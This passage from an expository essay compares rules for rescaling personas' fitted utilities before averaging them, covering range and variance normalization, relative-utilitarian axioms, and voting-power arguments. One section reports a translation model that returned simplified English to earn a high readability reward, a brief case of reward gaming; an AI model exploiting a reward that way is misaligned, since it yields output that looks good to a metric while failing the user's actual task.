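| Variance | 1.55 | 2.75 | 0.24 | −0.18 | −2.18 | −2.18 | Y |
| Mean absolute difference | 7.83 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 | Y |
| Median deviation | 13 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 8 | Y |
| Max-mean | 7 | 6 | 4.2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | X |
| Mean-min | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Z |

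Half of the listed outcomes win under at least one rule. The three rules under which Y wins can also produce different winners. If a seventh persona had the same utilities as B1, X would win under variance and mean-absolute-difference normalization, but Y would still win under median deviation.

Max-mean and mean-min give different results because of D. D's mean utility is close to its minimum, so mean-min divides by a small number and gives D a weight of 0.75, whereas max-mean gives it 0.15. If D hated Z as much as it now loves it, the two weights would be swapped. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules because they think a utility function and its mirror image should get equal weight. The problem gets worse with more outcomes. For a persona who loves one outcome out of 500 and is indifferent among the rest, the mean-min weight is 499 times the max-mean weight.

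### Why D's 8 is hard to defend

Z's win under raw averaging depends on D's utility for Z, which the answers can barely determine. Without D, Z has 3 points and X has 7. X would win if D's utility for Z were below 4.

But twenty identical answers fit a gap of 3 almost as well as a gap of 8, and D has no outcome between Z and the others that could help estimate the gap. A different prior or stopping rule could easily have produced a gap of 3 instead of 8.

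Range and variance normalization remove this particular problem. D has only two levels of utility, so dividing by the spread gives the same result whether the upper level is 3 or 8. But suppose D also preferred R to S by 1 noise unit. Under range normalization, that preference would count for 1/3 if D's utility for Z were 3 and for 1/8 if it were 8, so uncertainty about Z would affect how much D's other preferences count. Similarly, if a persona always rejected the asteroid, the lower the program set the asteroid's utility, the less that persona's views on everyday policies would count.

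### How far two rules can diverge

*Ratings and rankings* (2011), which discusses how to combine indicators into a single index, notes that rescaling each variable to run from 0 to 1 generally leaves the variances unequal, and that in those cases no linear rescaling can equalize both the ranges and the variances.

Changing from range to variance normalization multiplies a persona's weight by its range divided by its standard deviation. *Complementary upper bounds for fourth central moment with extensions and applications* (Sharma, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "studentized range" for this ratio and gives two classical inequalities that limit it. For an even number k of outcomes, the ratio lies between 2 and √(2k).

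The lower limit holds because every utility lies within half the range of the midpoint between worst and best. The average squared distance from the midpoint is therefore at most (range/2)². The mean minimizes the average squared distance, so the variance is also at most (range/2)², and the standard deviation is at most half the range. It reaches that maximum only if half of the outcomes are tied for best and the other half for worst, as they are for B1 and B2.

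The upper limit comes from *Remark On Variance Bounds* (Sharma, 2017), which separates the best and worst outcomes from the rest and writes the variance as a sum of three nonnegative terms. One is range²/(2k), and the other two are zero only if all the remaining outcomes sit exactly halfway between worst and best. The standard deviation is therefore at least range/√(2k). O1, O2 and O3 have exactly this minimum, so their ratio of range to standard deviation is 2/0.58 = 3.46, which is √12.

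The six-persona panel thus contains both extremes. Switching from range to variance normalization increases an O persona's weight relative to a B persona's by a factor of √12/2, or about 1.7. With k outcomes, the largest possible factor is √(2k)/2, which is about 14 for the 373 outcomes in the simulated citizen assembly and about 16 for a list of 500. Gilg and colleagues also compared personas on 6,000 tasks, for which the factor could reach about 55.

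The other two measures can diverge from the range more than variance does, because variance squares the distances, which makes the few extreme outcomes count for more. The median deviation is half the range for a bipolar persona but only 1/k of the range for an outlier persona. Replacing range with median deviation on a list of 500 outcomes could multiply the outlier persona's relative weight by 250. For mean absolute difference, the largest factor is about 125.

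Real personas will probably be much more alike than these limits suggest. The range of 500 utilities is typically about 6 standard deviations if they are drawn from a normal distribution, and about 3.5 if they are evenly spaced. Switching from range to variance would therefore raise the weight of a persona with normally distributed utilities, relative to one with evenly spaced utilities, by a factor of roughly 1.7, about the same as in the six-persona example. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted seem closer to a normal distribution, but they come from models answering as themselves. A simulated partisan who accepts one party's policies and rejects the other's might look more like B1.

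### When differences in shape change the winner

A difference in weights matters only if it favors one outcome over another. Let g_i be persona i's range-normalized advantage for x over y, which is negative if the persona prefers y, and let r_i be its range divided by its standard deviation. Range normalization compares x with y by the average of g_i, and variance normalization by the average of r_i g_i. The second average can be split in two:

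average of r_i g_i = (average r) × (average g) + covariance of r and g

The first term always has the same sign as the range-normalized result, so the two rules can disagree only if the covariance has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than the first term. If the shape of people's utilities is unrelated to which outcome they prefer, the covariance will be near zero in a large panel, and the rules will usually agree unless the outcomes are nearly tied.

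In the six-persona example, with x = X and y = Y, the average g is 0.083 and the average r is 2.85, so the first term is 0.24. The covariance is −0.44, because the personas who prefer Y are exactly those with outliers. The sum is −0.20, so Y wins. Sampling more personas from the same population would not help, because the covariance would approach its population value instead of shrinking to zero.

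Before averaging, a researcher can compute r_i for every persona and check whether it varies with party, income or anything else in the profile. If Republican personas had bipolar utilities and Democratic personas had utilities with outliers, choosing between range and variance normalization would in effect mean choosing how much weight each party gets.

### What happens when a model trains on the result

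Reinforcement-learning researchers face much the same choice of scales when they train a model on several rewards at once. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The standard method adds the rewards and then standardizes the total. Their alternative standardizes each reward over a group of sampled translations before adding the rewards together, which is variance normalization applied to rewards instead of people's utilities.

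For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the standard method raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese, and the readability measure scored it at 0.99. Standardizing the rewards before summing them gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A separate judge model preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% under the standard method. Ichihara and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher variance of the readability scores, which gave readability more influence on the sum.

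The experiment is good evidence that changing the scale can drastically alter a trained model's behavior, but weaker evidence for using variance normalization on people. In translation, both rewards imperfectly serve the same purpose, so a judge can say which system did better. No judge can do that for a panel whose members want different things. Similarly, *GDPO* (2026) standardizes each reward separately and gets better results on both format and correctness in a tool-use task, though the developers there want both.

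Rewards with equal variance can still influence the result unequally. Ichihara and colleagues show that a reward's correlation with the total depends on its correlations with the other rewards. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that standardized rewards reinforce each other in the sum when they correlate positively.

For personas, this means that like-minded people count together, as they would in a vote. After standardization, B1's covariance with the panel's total is 1 (for B1 itself) plus the sum of its correlations with the other five, which gives

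1 + 0.33 − 0.58 − 0.58 + 0 − 0.45 = −0.27

The target therefore has a slight negative correlation with B1's own utilities (−0.15), while its correlation with those of O2 and O3 is 0.79. This may still be fair, since a minority can lose even when every voter has one vote. But if a researcher accidentally included several near-copies of the same profile, standardizing each one would not correct for the duplication.

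### When the rules must agree

Every rescaling rule gives each persona a positive weight, so if all personas prefer x to y, x has the higher average under every rule. An outcome that every persona ranks first therefore always wins. The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which tests its country rankings under several normalizations, includes a similar check, in which a country that beats another on every comparison stays ahead under every method.

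The rules also agree if every persona's utilities have the same shape, meaning that one persona's list of values, sorted from lowest to highest, is a shifted and stretched copy of any other's. The personas can still disagree completely about which outcome gets which value. Each measure of spread is a fixed multiple of a persona's scale, and that multiple is the same for every persona, so changing the rule only multiplies all the normalized totals by a common factor. Raw averaging agrees with them too if the scales are equal. If some personas have the reversed shape, the four rules that treat mirror images alike still agree, but max-mean and mean-min may not.

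A list of only two outcomes always meets this condition. Each persona has one gap between its two utilities, and dividing by any measure of spread makes every persona's gap the same size, whether positive or negative. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that all the normalization rules then reduce to a majority vote, which ignores preference intensity. Raw averaging can still choose the outcome the minority prefers, as it did in the earlier choice between a stadium and a clinic.

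With more outcomes and varied shapes, range and variance normalization still must agree when one outcome's lead is large enough. Variance normalization must also put x ahead of y if the total range-normalized advantage among personas who prefer x, divided by the total among those who prefer y, exceeds the ratio of the panel's largest r_i to its smallest. In the six-persona example, the B personas favor X over Y by a total of 2 and the O personas favor Y by 1.5, a ratio of 1.33. This is below the r_i ratio of 1.73, so X's lead under range normalization didn't guarantee a lead under variance normalization.

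All of these rules fail for a persona who is indifferent among all the outcomes, because they would divide by zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a utility function as it is, which is harmless because it adds the same amount to every total. But fitted utilities are rarely exactly flat. Even if a persona has no preference between two outcomes, twenty random answers will typically produce an apparent gap of two or three tenths of a noise unit. Every normalization rule would enlarge these accidental differences until they counted as much as anyone else's real preferences, whereas raw averaging in noise units would leave them small.

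## Why give everyone the same range from worst to best?

Economists have discussed range normalization since at least 1951, when Kenneth Arrow mentioned it in his book on social choice. *Fair Utilitarianism* reports that Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. Economists now use the name *relative utilitarianism* for the rule of adding up range-normalized utilities. It uses the formula from the previous section, which sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. Its defenders give reasons for using that formula, and they take everyone's best and worst from one set of alternatives fixed in advance. For personas, that set is the outcome list.

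### The axioms

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that any method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking makes one person a dictator if it meets a few reasonable-looking conditions. One of these is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that society's ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person ranks x against y. Society therefore can't take into account how strongly people prefer x to y.

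*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example in which one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α. Arrow's condition forces society to rank the options the same way for every α between 0 and 1. Under relative utilitarianism, the totals are 1, 1 and 2α, so the third option is best if α is above one half and worst if it is below.

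Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken Arrow's condition so that intensity can count. They assume that every person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. They then look for a rule that produces a social ranking from any combination of individual preferences, and prove that only relative utilitarianism satisfies all seven of these axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | A rule it excludes |
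|---|---|---|
| Individualism | If everyone is indifferent among all outcomes, so is society. | Adding a fixed imaginary person to the panel |
| Non-triviality | Society is not always indifferent among all outcomes. | Calling every choice a tie |
| No ill will | If only one person has any preferences, society does not adopt their exact opposite. | Choosing the outcome with the lowest total |
| Anonymity | If two people swap preferences, the social ranking stays the same. | Counting one person twice |
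| Monotonicity | If someone who had no preferences acquires some but is still indifferent between x and y, society's ranking of x and y stays the same. | Weighting people by what others want |
| Continuity | A tiny change in one person's preferences does not make the social ranking jump, unless society becomes completely indifferent. | A bonus for people with identical preferences |
| Independence of redundant alternatives | If everyone is indifferent between z and some lottery over the other outcomes, preferences about z do not affect how society ranks those others. | Variance normalization |

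The continuity axiom needs its exception because society's preferences can change abruptly under relative utilitarianism. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, describe two people whose utilities for three outcomes are (1, 0.5 + ε, 0) and (0, 0.5 − 0.5ε, 1). The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1, so society prefers the second outcome for any positive ε but is indifferent among all three when ε is 0.

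### From the axioms to equal ranges

Börgers and Choo give a derivation that is easier to follow, using slightly different axioms. They begin with the Pareto axiom: if nobody prefers y to x and at least one person prefers x, society prefers x. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities. We can put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding the weights, which gives

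U(x) = Σ w_i v_i(x)

where v_i is person i's range-normalized utility and every w_i is positive. So far this excludes very little. If w_i were 1 divided by the standard deviation of v_i, for example, the formula would be variance normalization.

The next assumption is *separability*, which means that the ratio of two people's weights depends only on those two people's preferences. For any three people, the ratios w_1/w_2, w_2/w_3 and w_3/w_1 multiply to 1. If person 2's preferences change, the third ratio stays the same, so the first two must change by factors that cancel out. The first factor can't depend on person 3 and the second can't depend on person 1, so both depend on person 2 alone. Each person's weight therefore depends only on that person's own preferences.

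The redundancy axiom then makes the weight constant. Suppose a persona's normalized utilities for five outcomes are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and all the other personas are indifferent among the first, third and fifth outcomes. The third outcome is redundant because everyone is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 40% chance of the first and a 60% chance of the fifth. Now suppose the persona's utility for the third outcome rises from 0.4 to 1. The third outcome is still redundant, because everyone is indifferent between it and the first. The persona's weight relative to the others must therefore stay the same. By separability, the same is true if the other personas have different preferences.

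A researcher can repeat this step, changing one outcome at a time and always leaving some other outcome at 1 and another at 0. Börgers and Choo go from the utilities above to 0.1, 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 in five steps. With enough outcomes, steps like these can connect any two sets of preferences. A person's weight is therefore the same whatever they prefer, and anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

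Variance normalization fails at the redundancy step. In the six-persona example, O1's utilities for X, Y, Z, R, S and T are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 1. If O1's utility for X rises to 2, O1's standard deviation rises from 0.58 to 0.69, and its weight falls from 1.73 to 1.46. The weight would fall even if X were redundant because everyone else was indifferent among X, Y and R. O1's range is still 2, so its weight under range normalization doesn't change.

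The axioms also exclude some rules that a developer might want. Börgers and Choo note that separability prevents extra protection for people whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, and that the redundancy axiom prevents giving someone less weight for having bad taste. A developer who wanted to give less weight to a persona like the evil character in Gilg and colleagues' experiment would have to leave it off the panel or drop an axiom.

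### A false theorem and what survived it

Dhillon published a related derivation on her own in 1998, but Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, showed that one of its theorems is false. They don't know whether the theorem can be repaired, and Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, still describe the question as open. The derivation above is a new proof from similar axioms, and it covers only a restricted set of preference combinations. Börgers and Choo's construction of that set needs more than six times as many outcomes as people, so the 373 outcomes in the simulated citizen assembly would be enough for only 62 personas.

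Börgers and Choo correct a side remark in the 1999 paper that monotonicity alone implies separability. The counterexample is a rule with a bonus for shared preferences, which might give one persona a weight of 1 but two identical personas a combined weight of 3. If the preferences of one of the two changed very slightly, their combined weight would drop to 2. The continuity axiom excludes this kind of jump, so the counterexample does not affect the 1999 theorem.

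### Personas who disagree about the facts

Two personas may disagree about a policy because they want different things or because they expect different outcomes. Dhillon and Mertens rule out the second cause by using lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. Brandl extends their result to people with different beliefs. Under his rule, society averages everyone's probabilities, adds up their range-normalized utilities for each outcome, and uses both to calculate expected utility.

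Averaging beliefs separately from utilities can overturn a preference that nobody opposes. To illustrate one of Brandl's numerical examples, suppose a renter is 90% sure that a housing bill will lower prices, and a homeowner is 90% sure that it will raise them. The renter gives lower prices a utility of 1, higher prices 0 and no change 0.9. The homeowner gives lower prices 0, higher prices 1 and no change 0.8. Each expects a utility of 0.9 from the bill, so the renter is indifferent and the homeowner is in favor. Under the Pareto axiom, society would prefer the bill, even though each person expects the outcome that the other ranks worst. Brandl's rule averages their beliefs, which gives a 50% chance that prices will fall. The bill then has a mean utility of 0.5, compared with 0.85 for no change, so society rejects it.

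Brandl's proof of this requires a weaker Pareto condition and a new monotonicity axiom that applies only where differences in belief are irrelevant. It also requires at least three people and four outcomes, and it excludes panels whose members all have either the same utilities or exactly opposite ones.

Utilities fitted to forced choices combine a persona's beliefs with its desires. If a persona picks "Congress passes the housing bill," its answer reflects both what it expects the bill to do and what it wants. Applying Brandl's rule would require asking each persona how likely the possible results are and fitting utilities to descriptions of those results. Range-normalizing its utilities for the bill itself would be a different rule, and his theorem doesn't cover it.

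### Equal strength and equal satisfaction

Karni and Weymark derive equal ranges with a shorter argument that doesn't compare different combinations of preferences. They measure how much a person likes an outcome by finding an equally good gamble between that person's best and worst outcomes. If a persona finds a clinic as good as a 70% chance of its best outcome, and a stadium as good as a 40% chance, its preference for the clinic over the stadium has a strength of 0.3.

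The *impartiality* axiom covers cases in which only two people care about a choice. If one prefers the clinic and the other prefers the stadium, each with strength 0.3, society must be indifferent. In the weighted sum, this means 0.3w_1 − 0.3w_2 = 0, so the weights are equal.

The proof is short because the measure of strength already contains the range rule. Someone who thinks the gap between best and worst is larger for one person than for another will reject the measure before considering the axiom. Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgment and accept that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ.

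The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that people who equate well-being with the satisfaction of preferences must give everyone the same range. If two people each get the outcome they rank highest, both have their preferences completely satisfied. If each gets the outcome they rank lowest, their preferences are satisfied equally badly. Each person's preferences among lotteries then determine where other outcomes lie between those points. Anyone who objects that one person's best outcome is better for them than another's must be appealing to something besides preferences, such as pleasure or relief.

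Hausman did not recommend this. He thought the resulting comparisons had no moral importance, and he concluded that well-being must be something other than the satisfaction of preferences. His argument is therefore useful to someone who already accepts the preference view of well-being, but it gives anyone else a reason to doubt that view. A later section discusses whether there are further facts to compare.

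### Exaggeration

Aziz lists several practical reasons for normalizing utilities, including limiting strategic exaggeration. If people report their own utilities and society adds them up, anyone can gain influence by multiplying all their numbers by a thousand. Dividing each person's numbers by the range between their highest and lowest cancels the multiplication.

Giving everyone the same range does not stop personas from gaining by misreporting their scores, however. Once everyone's scores run from 0 to 1, the procedure resembles *range voting*, which *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes as scoring each candidate from 0 to 1 and electing the one with the highest sum. In the six-persona example, X beats Y by 3.5 to 3. If O1 and O2 gave their favorite, Y, a score of 1 and everything else 0, X's total would fall to 2.5 and Y would win.

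This reason mostly does not apply to personas. A persona never reports a scale. It answers one forced choice at a time, normally without knowing that its answers will be averaged. A stronger worry is that the profile writers could exaggerate. Adding "holds very firm convictions" to a profile might make the persona's answers more consistent and so increase its weight in a raw average. Range normalization would limit that increase, but so would any other rule that equalizes the spread of utilities.

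Aziz adds another justification, which doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If an outcome achieves 90% of the highest possible total of normalized utilities, no available outcome can give everyone over a ninth more utility, measured from the zero points used in that total. This remains true if anyone's utilities are later rescaled. The guarantee is useful for an AI that learns its target imperfectly. But the same proof works for any positive weights, as long as the zero points stay fixed, so it gives no reason to prefer equal ranges to other rules.

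### Is it the only fair rule?

Equal ranges treat everyone alike, which is an obvious argument for them, but the economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that other rules are just as symmetric. For example, the unit-sum rule can set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and scale each person's utilities to add up to 1. This equalizes people's average utility, while range normalization equalizes their maximum utility. Sen saw no difference in fairness between the two rules, yet they can lead to different choices. In the six-persona example, range normalization selects X and the unit-sum rule selects Z.

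Economists also use alternatives to range normalization. In *On the fair division of a random object*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019) divide each person's utility by its mean, which lets them say an object is worth 40% more than average to Ann but only 20% more to Bob. They call this natural but not the only option, and mention range normalization as another familiar one.

Sen's objection defeats the argument from symmetry alone, because all of these rules satisfy anonymity. The axiomatic argument still stands, because unit-sum violates the redundancy axiom. Raising someone's utility for a middling outcome raises their sum and so lowers their weight. The remaining dispute is whether that axiom is convincing. Brandl defends it as a consistency requirement. If two situations offer the same possible combinations of utilities, society should trade people's utilities off in the same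 way in both, and a redundant outcome adds no new combination. A supporter of unit-sum could reply that people's utilities for middling outcomes show how easily they are pleased, but this assumes that the utilities are evidence of a person's capacity for satisfaction, which preferences alone cannot show.

### Mild preferences

Suppose one persona thinks every policy on a list would be more or less fine, while another would face deportation under one of them. Range normalization sets the gap between each persona's best and worst policies to 1, so a slight annoyance for the first can cancel out a disaster for the second. Sen raised the related concern that society might want to account for differences in people's capacity for satisfaction, for instance to give special consideration to people with disabilities.

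The axioms cannot resolve this objection because relative utilitarianism takes only preferences over lotteries as its input, and these don't show how much one persona cares compared with another. If two personas rank every lottery identically, they get identical normalized utilities, even if one cares a hundred times as much. Karni and Weymark would accept this result as a consequence of treating people as equals, much as an election gives one vote each to an indifferent citizen and a desperate one.

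A better reply is that the outcome list may be too short. We call the first persona's preferences mild because we imagine it would care far more about losing its home or its child. If the list included those outcomes, its preferences over policies might take up only 0.02 of its range, while the threat of deportation might account for 0.5 of the other persona's. Equal ranges are much easier to defend when the list includes the best and worst things that could happen to anybody. The choice of list is therefore very important, and a later section discusses it.

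### The number of stars

A long list creates the opposite problem if someone has intense preferences about things nobody can change. In a thought experiment from an online discussion of this rule, agents A and B have the same everyday preferences and differ only in that A also cares intensely about whether the Milky Way has an odd number of stars.

Suppose A's and B's everyday preferences each span 1 unit of utility, and an odd number of stars is worth another 9 units to A but nothing to B. A's range is then 10 and B's is 1. After range normalization, everyday matters span a tenth of A's scale and all of B's. If both want the same vacant apartment equally in their original units, B's preference counts ten times as much as A's. But nobody could tell A and B apart by watching them, since neither can choose the number of stars.

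A defender might consistently say that A really does care less about apartments, relative to everything else it wants, but then A's influence on housing depends on how much it cares about the stars. A more practical answer is to take the best and worst only from outcomes that someone could bring about. This excludes the stars and gives A and B equal weight.

Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, derive a rule that measures each person's range only over the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes and lotteries where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Since B doesn't care about stars, changing an outcome's number from even to odd makes A better off and B no worse off. Only odd-numbered outcomes are therefore on the frontier, so the stars don't affect A's range under this rule either.

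This rule can also choose a different winner. In the six-persona example, X is at least as good as R, S and T for everyone, and better for someone in each case, so the frontier contains only X, Y, Z and lotteries over them. The O personas' utilities on the frontier run from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, which doubles their weight. The totals become 5 for X, 6 for Y and 4 for Z, so Y wins instead of X. However, a persona's weight now depends on what the others want, which violates separability. For example, if a third agent preferred an even number of stars, A's interest in the stars would again reduce A's weight.

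### Estimating the endpoints

Range normalization also has a statistical problem when the utilities are fitted. It sets a persona's scale using only the best and worst outcomes, which a Thurstonian fit usually estimates least precisely. A middling outcome has others close to it both above and below, whereas the best outcome has others only below it and wins most of its comparisons easily. With normal noise, a comparison across a gap of 2 noise units gives about a fifth as much information about the gap as a comparison between equals. Across a gap of 3, it gives about 1/44 as much.

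Suppose the fitted utilities of 500 outcomes have a range of 6 standard deviations, and each utility has an independent error of half a standard deviation. The range then has an error of about 0.7 standard deviations, or 12%. The same errors would change the standard deviation by only about 2% from one fit to the next, because they mostly cancel out over 500 outcomes. When several outcomes are nearly tied for best, the one with the largest upward error becomes the fitted best, which biases the range upward.

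Random errors of 12% in individual weights would do little harm in a large panel. Systematic errors are more serious. For example, all of one party's personas could lose weight because the fitting program places an outcome they always reject too low. Extra comparisons among each persona's top and bottom ten outcomes would help, provided the answers vary.

Karni and Weymark's definition suggests a way to avoid estimating the endpoints' positions. A researcher could offer a persona a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble between its best and worst outcomes, then adjust the odds until the persona is indifferent. The gamble's probability of the best outcome is then the certain outcome's range-normalized utility. This method requires personas to handle probabilities sensibly, and it works poorly if the worst outcome is a catastrophe. If the worst outcome is the asteroid, a persona might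 demand a 99.90% chance of its best outcome before it would give up a certain kayak and a 99.91% chance before it would give up a certain horse, and its answers are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish the two.

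## Why give everyone the same variance instead?

Range normalization sets a persona's scale from just two outcomes, however many are on the list, while variance normalization uses them all. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes the main case for variance normalization, arguing that it is the most plausible way to give all individuals or theories an equal say. Most of the paper's arguments are about moral theories, such as utilitarianism. Applying them to a panel means replacing each theory with a persona, and the probability that the theory is correct with the persona's share of the panel.

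### Equal say

The *principle of equal say* holds that if someone considers two theories equally likely, the theories should have equal influence on that person's decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues first illustrate it with a case of unequal influence. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. We could put the two on one scale by setting their stakes equal in a world with one inhabitant. But in a world of billions, the stakes would then be far higher on the total view than on the average view. Someone who thought the average view far more likely would still have to follow the total view almost every time. If we instead set the stakes equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view would nearly always determine the decision.

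Any rule that equates a single comparison, such as the value of an extra dollar, has the same defect.

### Four shapes of utility function

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues test the rescaling rules on four shapes of utility function. The B and O personas in the six-persona example have the Bipolar and Outlier shapes, respectively. In a Top-Heavy function, nearly every outcome is close to the best and a few are terrible. A Bottom-Heavy function is the reverse, like persona D's, who cares only about Z.

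Suppose four personas each assign utilities from 0 to 1 to 100 outcomes. The Bipolar persona gives half of them 0 and half 1. The Outlier persona gives one outcome 0, one 1 and the rest 0.5. The Top-Heavy persona gives one outcome 0 and the rest 1, and the Bottom-Heavy persona gives one outcome 1 and the rest 0. The table shows the utility gap between each persona's best and worst outcomes after rescaling.

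| Rule | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-Heavy | Bottom-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 2 | 2 | 100 | 1.01 |
| Mean-min | 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 100 |
| Variance | 2 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.98 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Median deviation | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The max-mean and mean-min rows show how unequally those two rules treat personas that are mirror images of each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to range normalization because it ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. The Bipolar persona has a full unit at stake in half of all pairs of outcomes, while the Outlier persona has that much at stake in only one pair out of 4,950. The researchers think range normalization therefore gives the Bipolar persona too much power. The last three rules all correct for this, but by very different amounts, and they admit that intuition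 doesn't settle which amount is right.

### Sophie and the murderer

Their main example against range normalization involves a woman called Sophie. She gives 1% credence to an absolutist moral theory on which lying is always wrong, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

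Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Suppose that Sophie's family has four members and that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. The utilitarian scale then spans 20 billion lives, and saving four covers one five-billionth of it. Even with absolutism weighted at 1% and utilitarianism at 99%, the case against lying is about 50 million times as strong as the case for it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%, and they find this incredible.

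The example is a serious problem for range normalization, but variance normalization doesn't automatically solve it. If the absolutist theory divides Sophie's options evenly into right and wrong, she should lie only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is below about 200 lives. With equally weighted options that include both extremes, the standard deviation could be that low only if there were at least five quadrillion options. With 500, the absolutist theory would still easily outweigh the utilitarian one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by their prior probability, which could make the extremes count for almost nothing, but then the result depends heavily on the weights.

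In a similar but less extreme case, 99 personas each prefer a policy by 0.005 of their range, and one Bipolar persona puts it in the bad half of its list. Range normalization gives the Bipolar persona 1 point against the others' combined 0.495, so the Bipolar persona wins. If each of the 99 has a range 20 times its standard deviation, variance normalization gives the Bipolar persona 2 points against their combined 9.9, so it loses.

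Whether this is an improvement depends on why the single persona objects. If the policy would get that persona deported and save the others a few dollars in tax, range normalization seems to give the better answer. Sophie's case is persuasive largely because it seems absurd to treat one lie as the worst thing that could happen, but a particular policy really could be among the worst things that could happen to someone.

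### Distance from indifference

A persona who is indifferent among all outcomes has no effect on which outcome has the highest average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a persona's say by how far its utilities are from total indifference. With k outcomes, a persona's utilities are the coordinates of a point in k-dimensional space. An indifferent persona gives every outcome the same utility a, so the points for all possible indifferent personas form the line (a, a, …, a). A persona's say is the distance from its point to the nearest point on this line.

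With ordinary Euclidean distance, the nearest point is the one whose a minimizes

√[ Σ (u(x) − a)² ]

Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives Σ (u(x) − a) = 0, so a is the persona's mean utility. The distance is then √k times the standard deviation. Since √k is the same for everyone, giving all personas the same distance means giving them the same variance.

Other distance metrics lead to other rules. The *sum metric* adds the absolute differences between the coordinates. Raising a slightly moves it closer to every utility above it and farther from every utility below it, so the total is smallest when equally many utilities lie on each side. The nearest a is therefore the median, and the distance is k times the median deviation. The *maximum metric* counts only the largest difference, so the nearest a is halfway between the best and worst utilities, and the distance is half the range.

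Personas B1 and O1 from the six-persona example show how much the choice matters. B1's utilities are 2, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 0, and O1's are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 1.

| Metric | Rule it supports | B1's distance | O1's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Variance | 2.45 | 1.41 |
| Sum | Median deviation | 6 | 2 |
| Maximum | Range | 1 | 1 |

So range normalization also gives everyone an equal say, if we measure it with the maximum metric. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this and note that infinitely many other metrics lie between these. They acknowledge that Euclidean distance isn't obviously correct and conclude only that the rule should correspond to some natural notion of distance, which excludes max-mean and mean-min. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the same argument with Euclidean distance alone and say that variance is the only rule that passes, which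 is too strong given the other two metrics.

The best reason offered for Euclidean distance is that it treats all directions in the space alike, so rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged. This property means little here because each axis stands for an outcome. A rotation might replace the clinic's axis with 0.6 times the clinic plus 0.8 times the stadium, which isn't an outcome or even a lottery, since the weights don't add up to 1.

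Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe equal say as giving every theory the same credit for moving utilities away from indifference. With a credit of 1, the sum metric allows a total movement of 1, however we divide it among outcomes. The maximum metric allows us to move every outcome by 1. The Euclidean metric, which corresponds to variance normalization, allows us to move one outcome by about 1, or 100 outcomes by 0.1 each, for a total of 10. Variance normalization thus allows more total movement to personas who care about many things than to those who care about few, but less than the maximum metric would. It is a sensible compromise between the other two rules, but the idea of equal say doesn't require it.

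### Voting power

MacAskill and colleagues find a second argument more convincing. It uses the concept of *voting power*, the probability that one person's vote decides an election if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely.

Suppose a developer adds one persona with a very small weight to a panel whose preferences are unknown. The newcomer changes the choice between x and y only if the rest of the panel is nearly tied and leans the other way. For instance, suppose the panel's total advantage for x over y is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. A newcomer who favors x by 1 changes the result if the total is between −1 and 0, which has a probability of 5%. A newcomer who favors x by 3 changes it with a probability of 15%. The chance of being decisive is proportional to the newcomer's utility gap:

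chance of changing the choice = c · |u(x) − u(y)|

If we average this over all pairs of outcomes, we get c times the mean absolute difference. So to give everyone the same chance of being decisive, we normalize the mean absolute difference.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think we should also count how much each success is worth. Utilitarians, they note, care much less about getting their way when the choice is whether to prick someone with a pin than when a million lives depend on it. The persona who favors x by 3 is three times as likely to succeed as the one who favors x by 1, and also gains three times as much from succeeding. Its expected gain is therefore nine times as large, 0.45 compared with 0.05. In general,

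expected gain = c · [u(x) − u(y)]²

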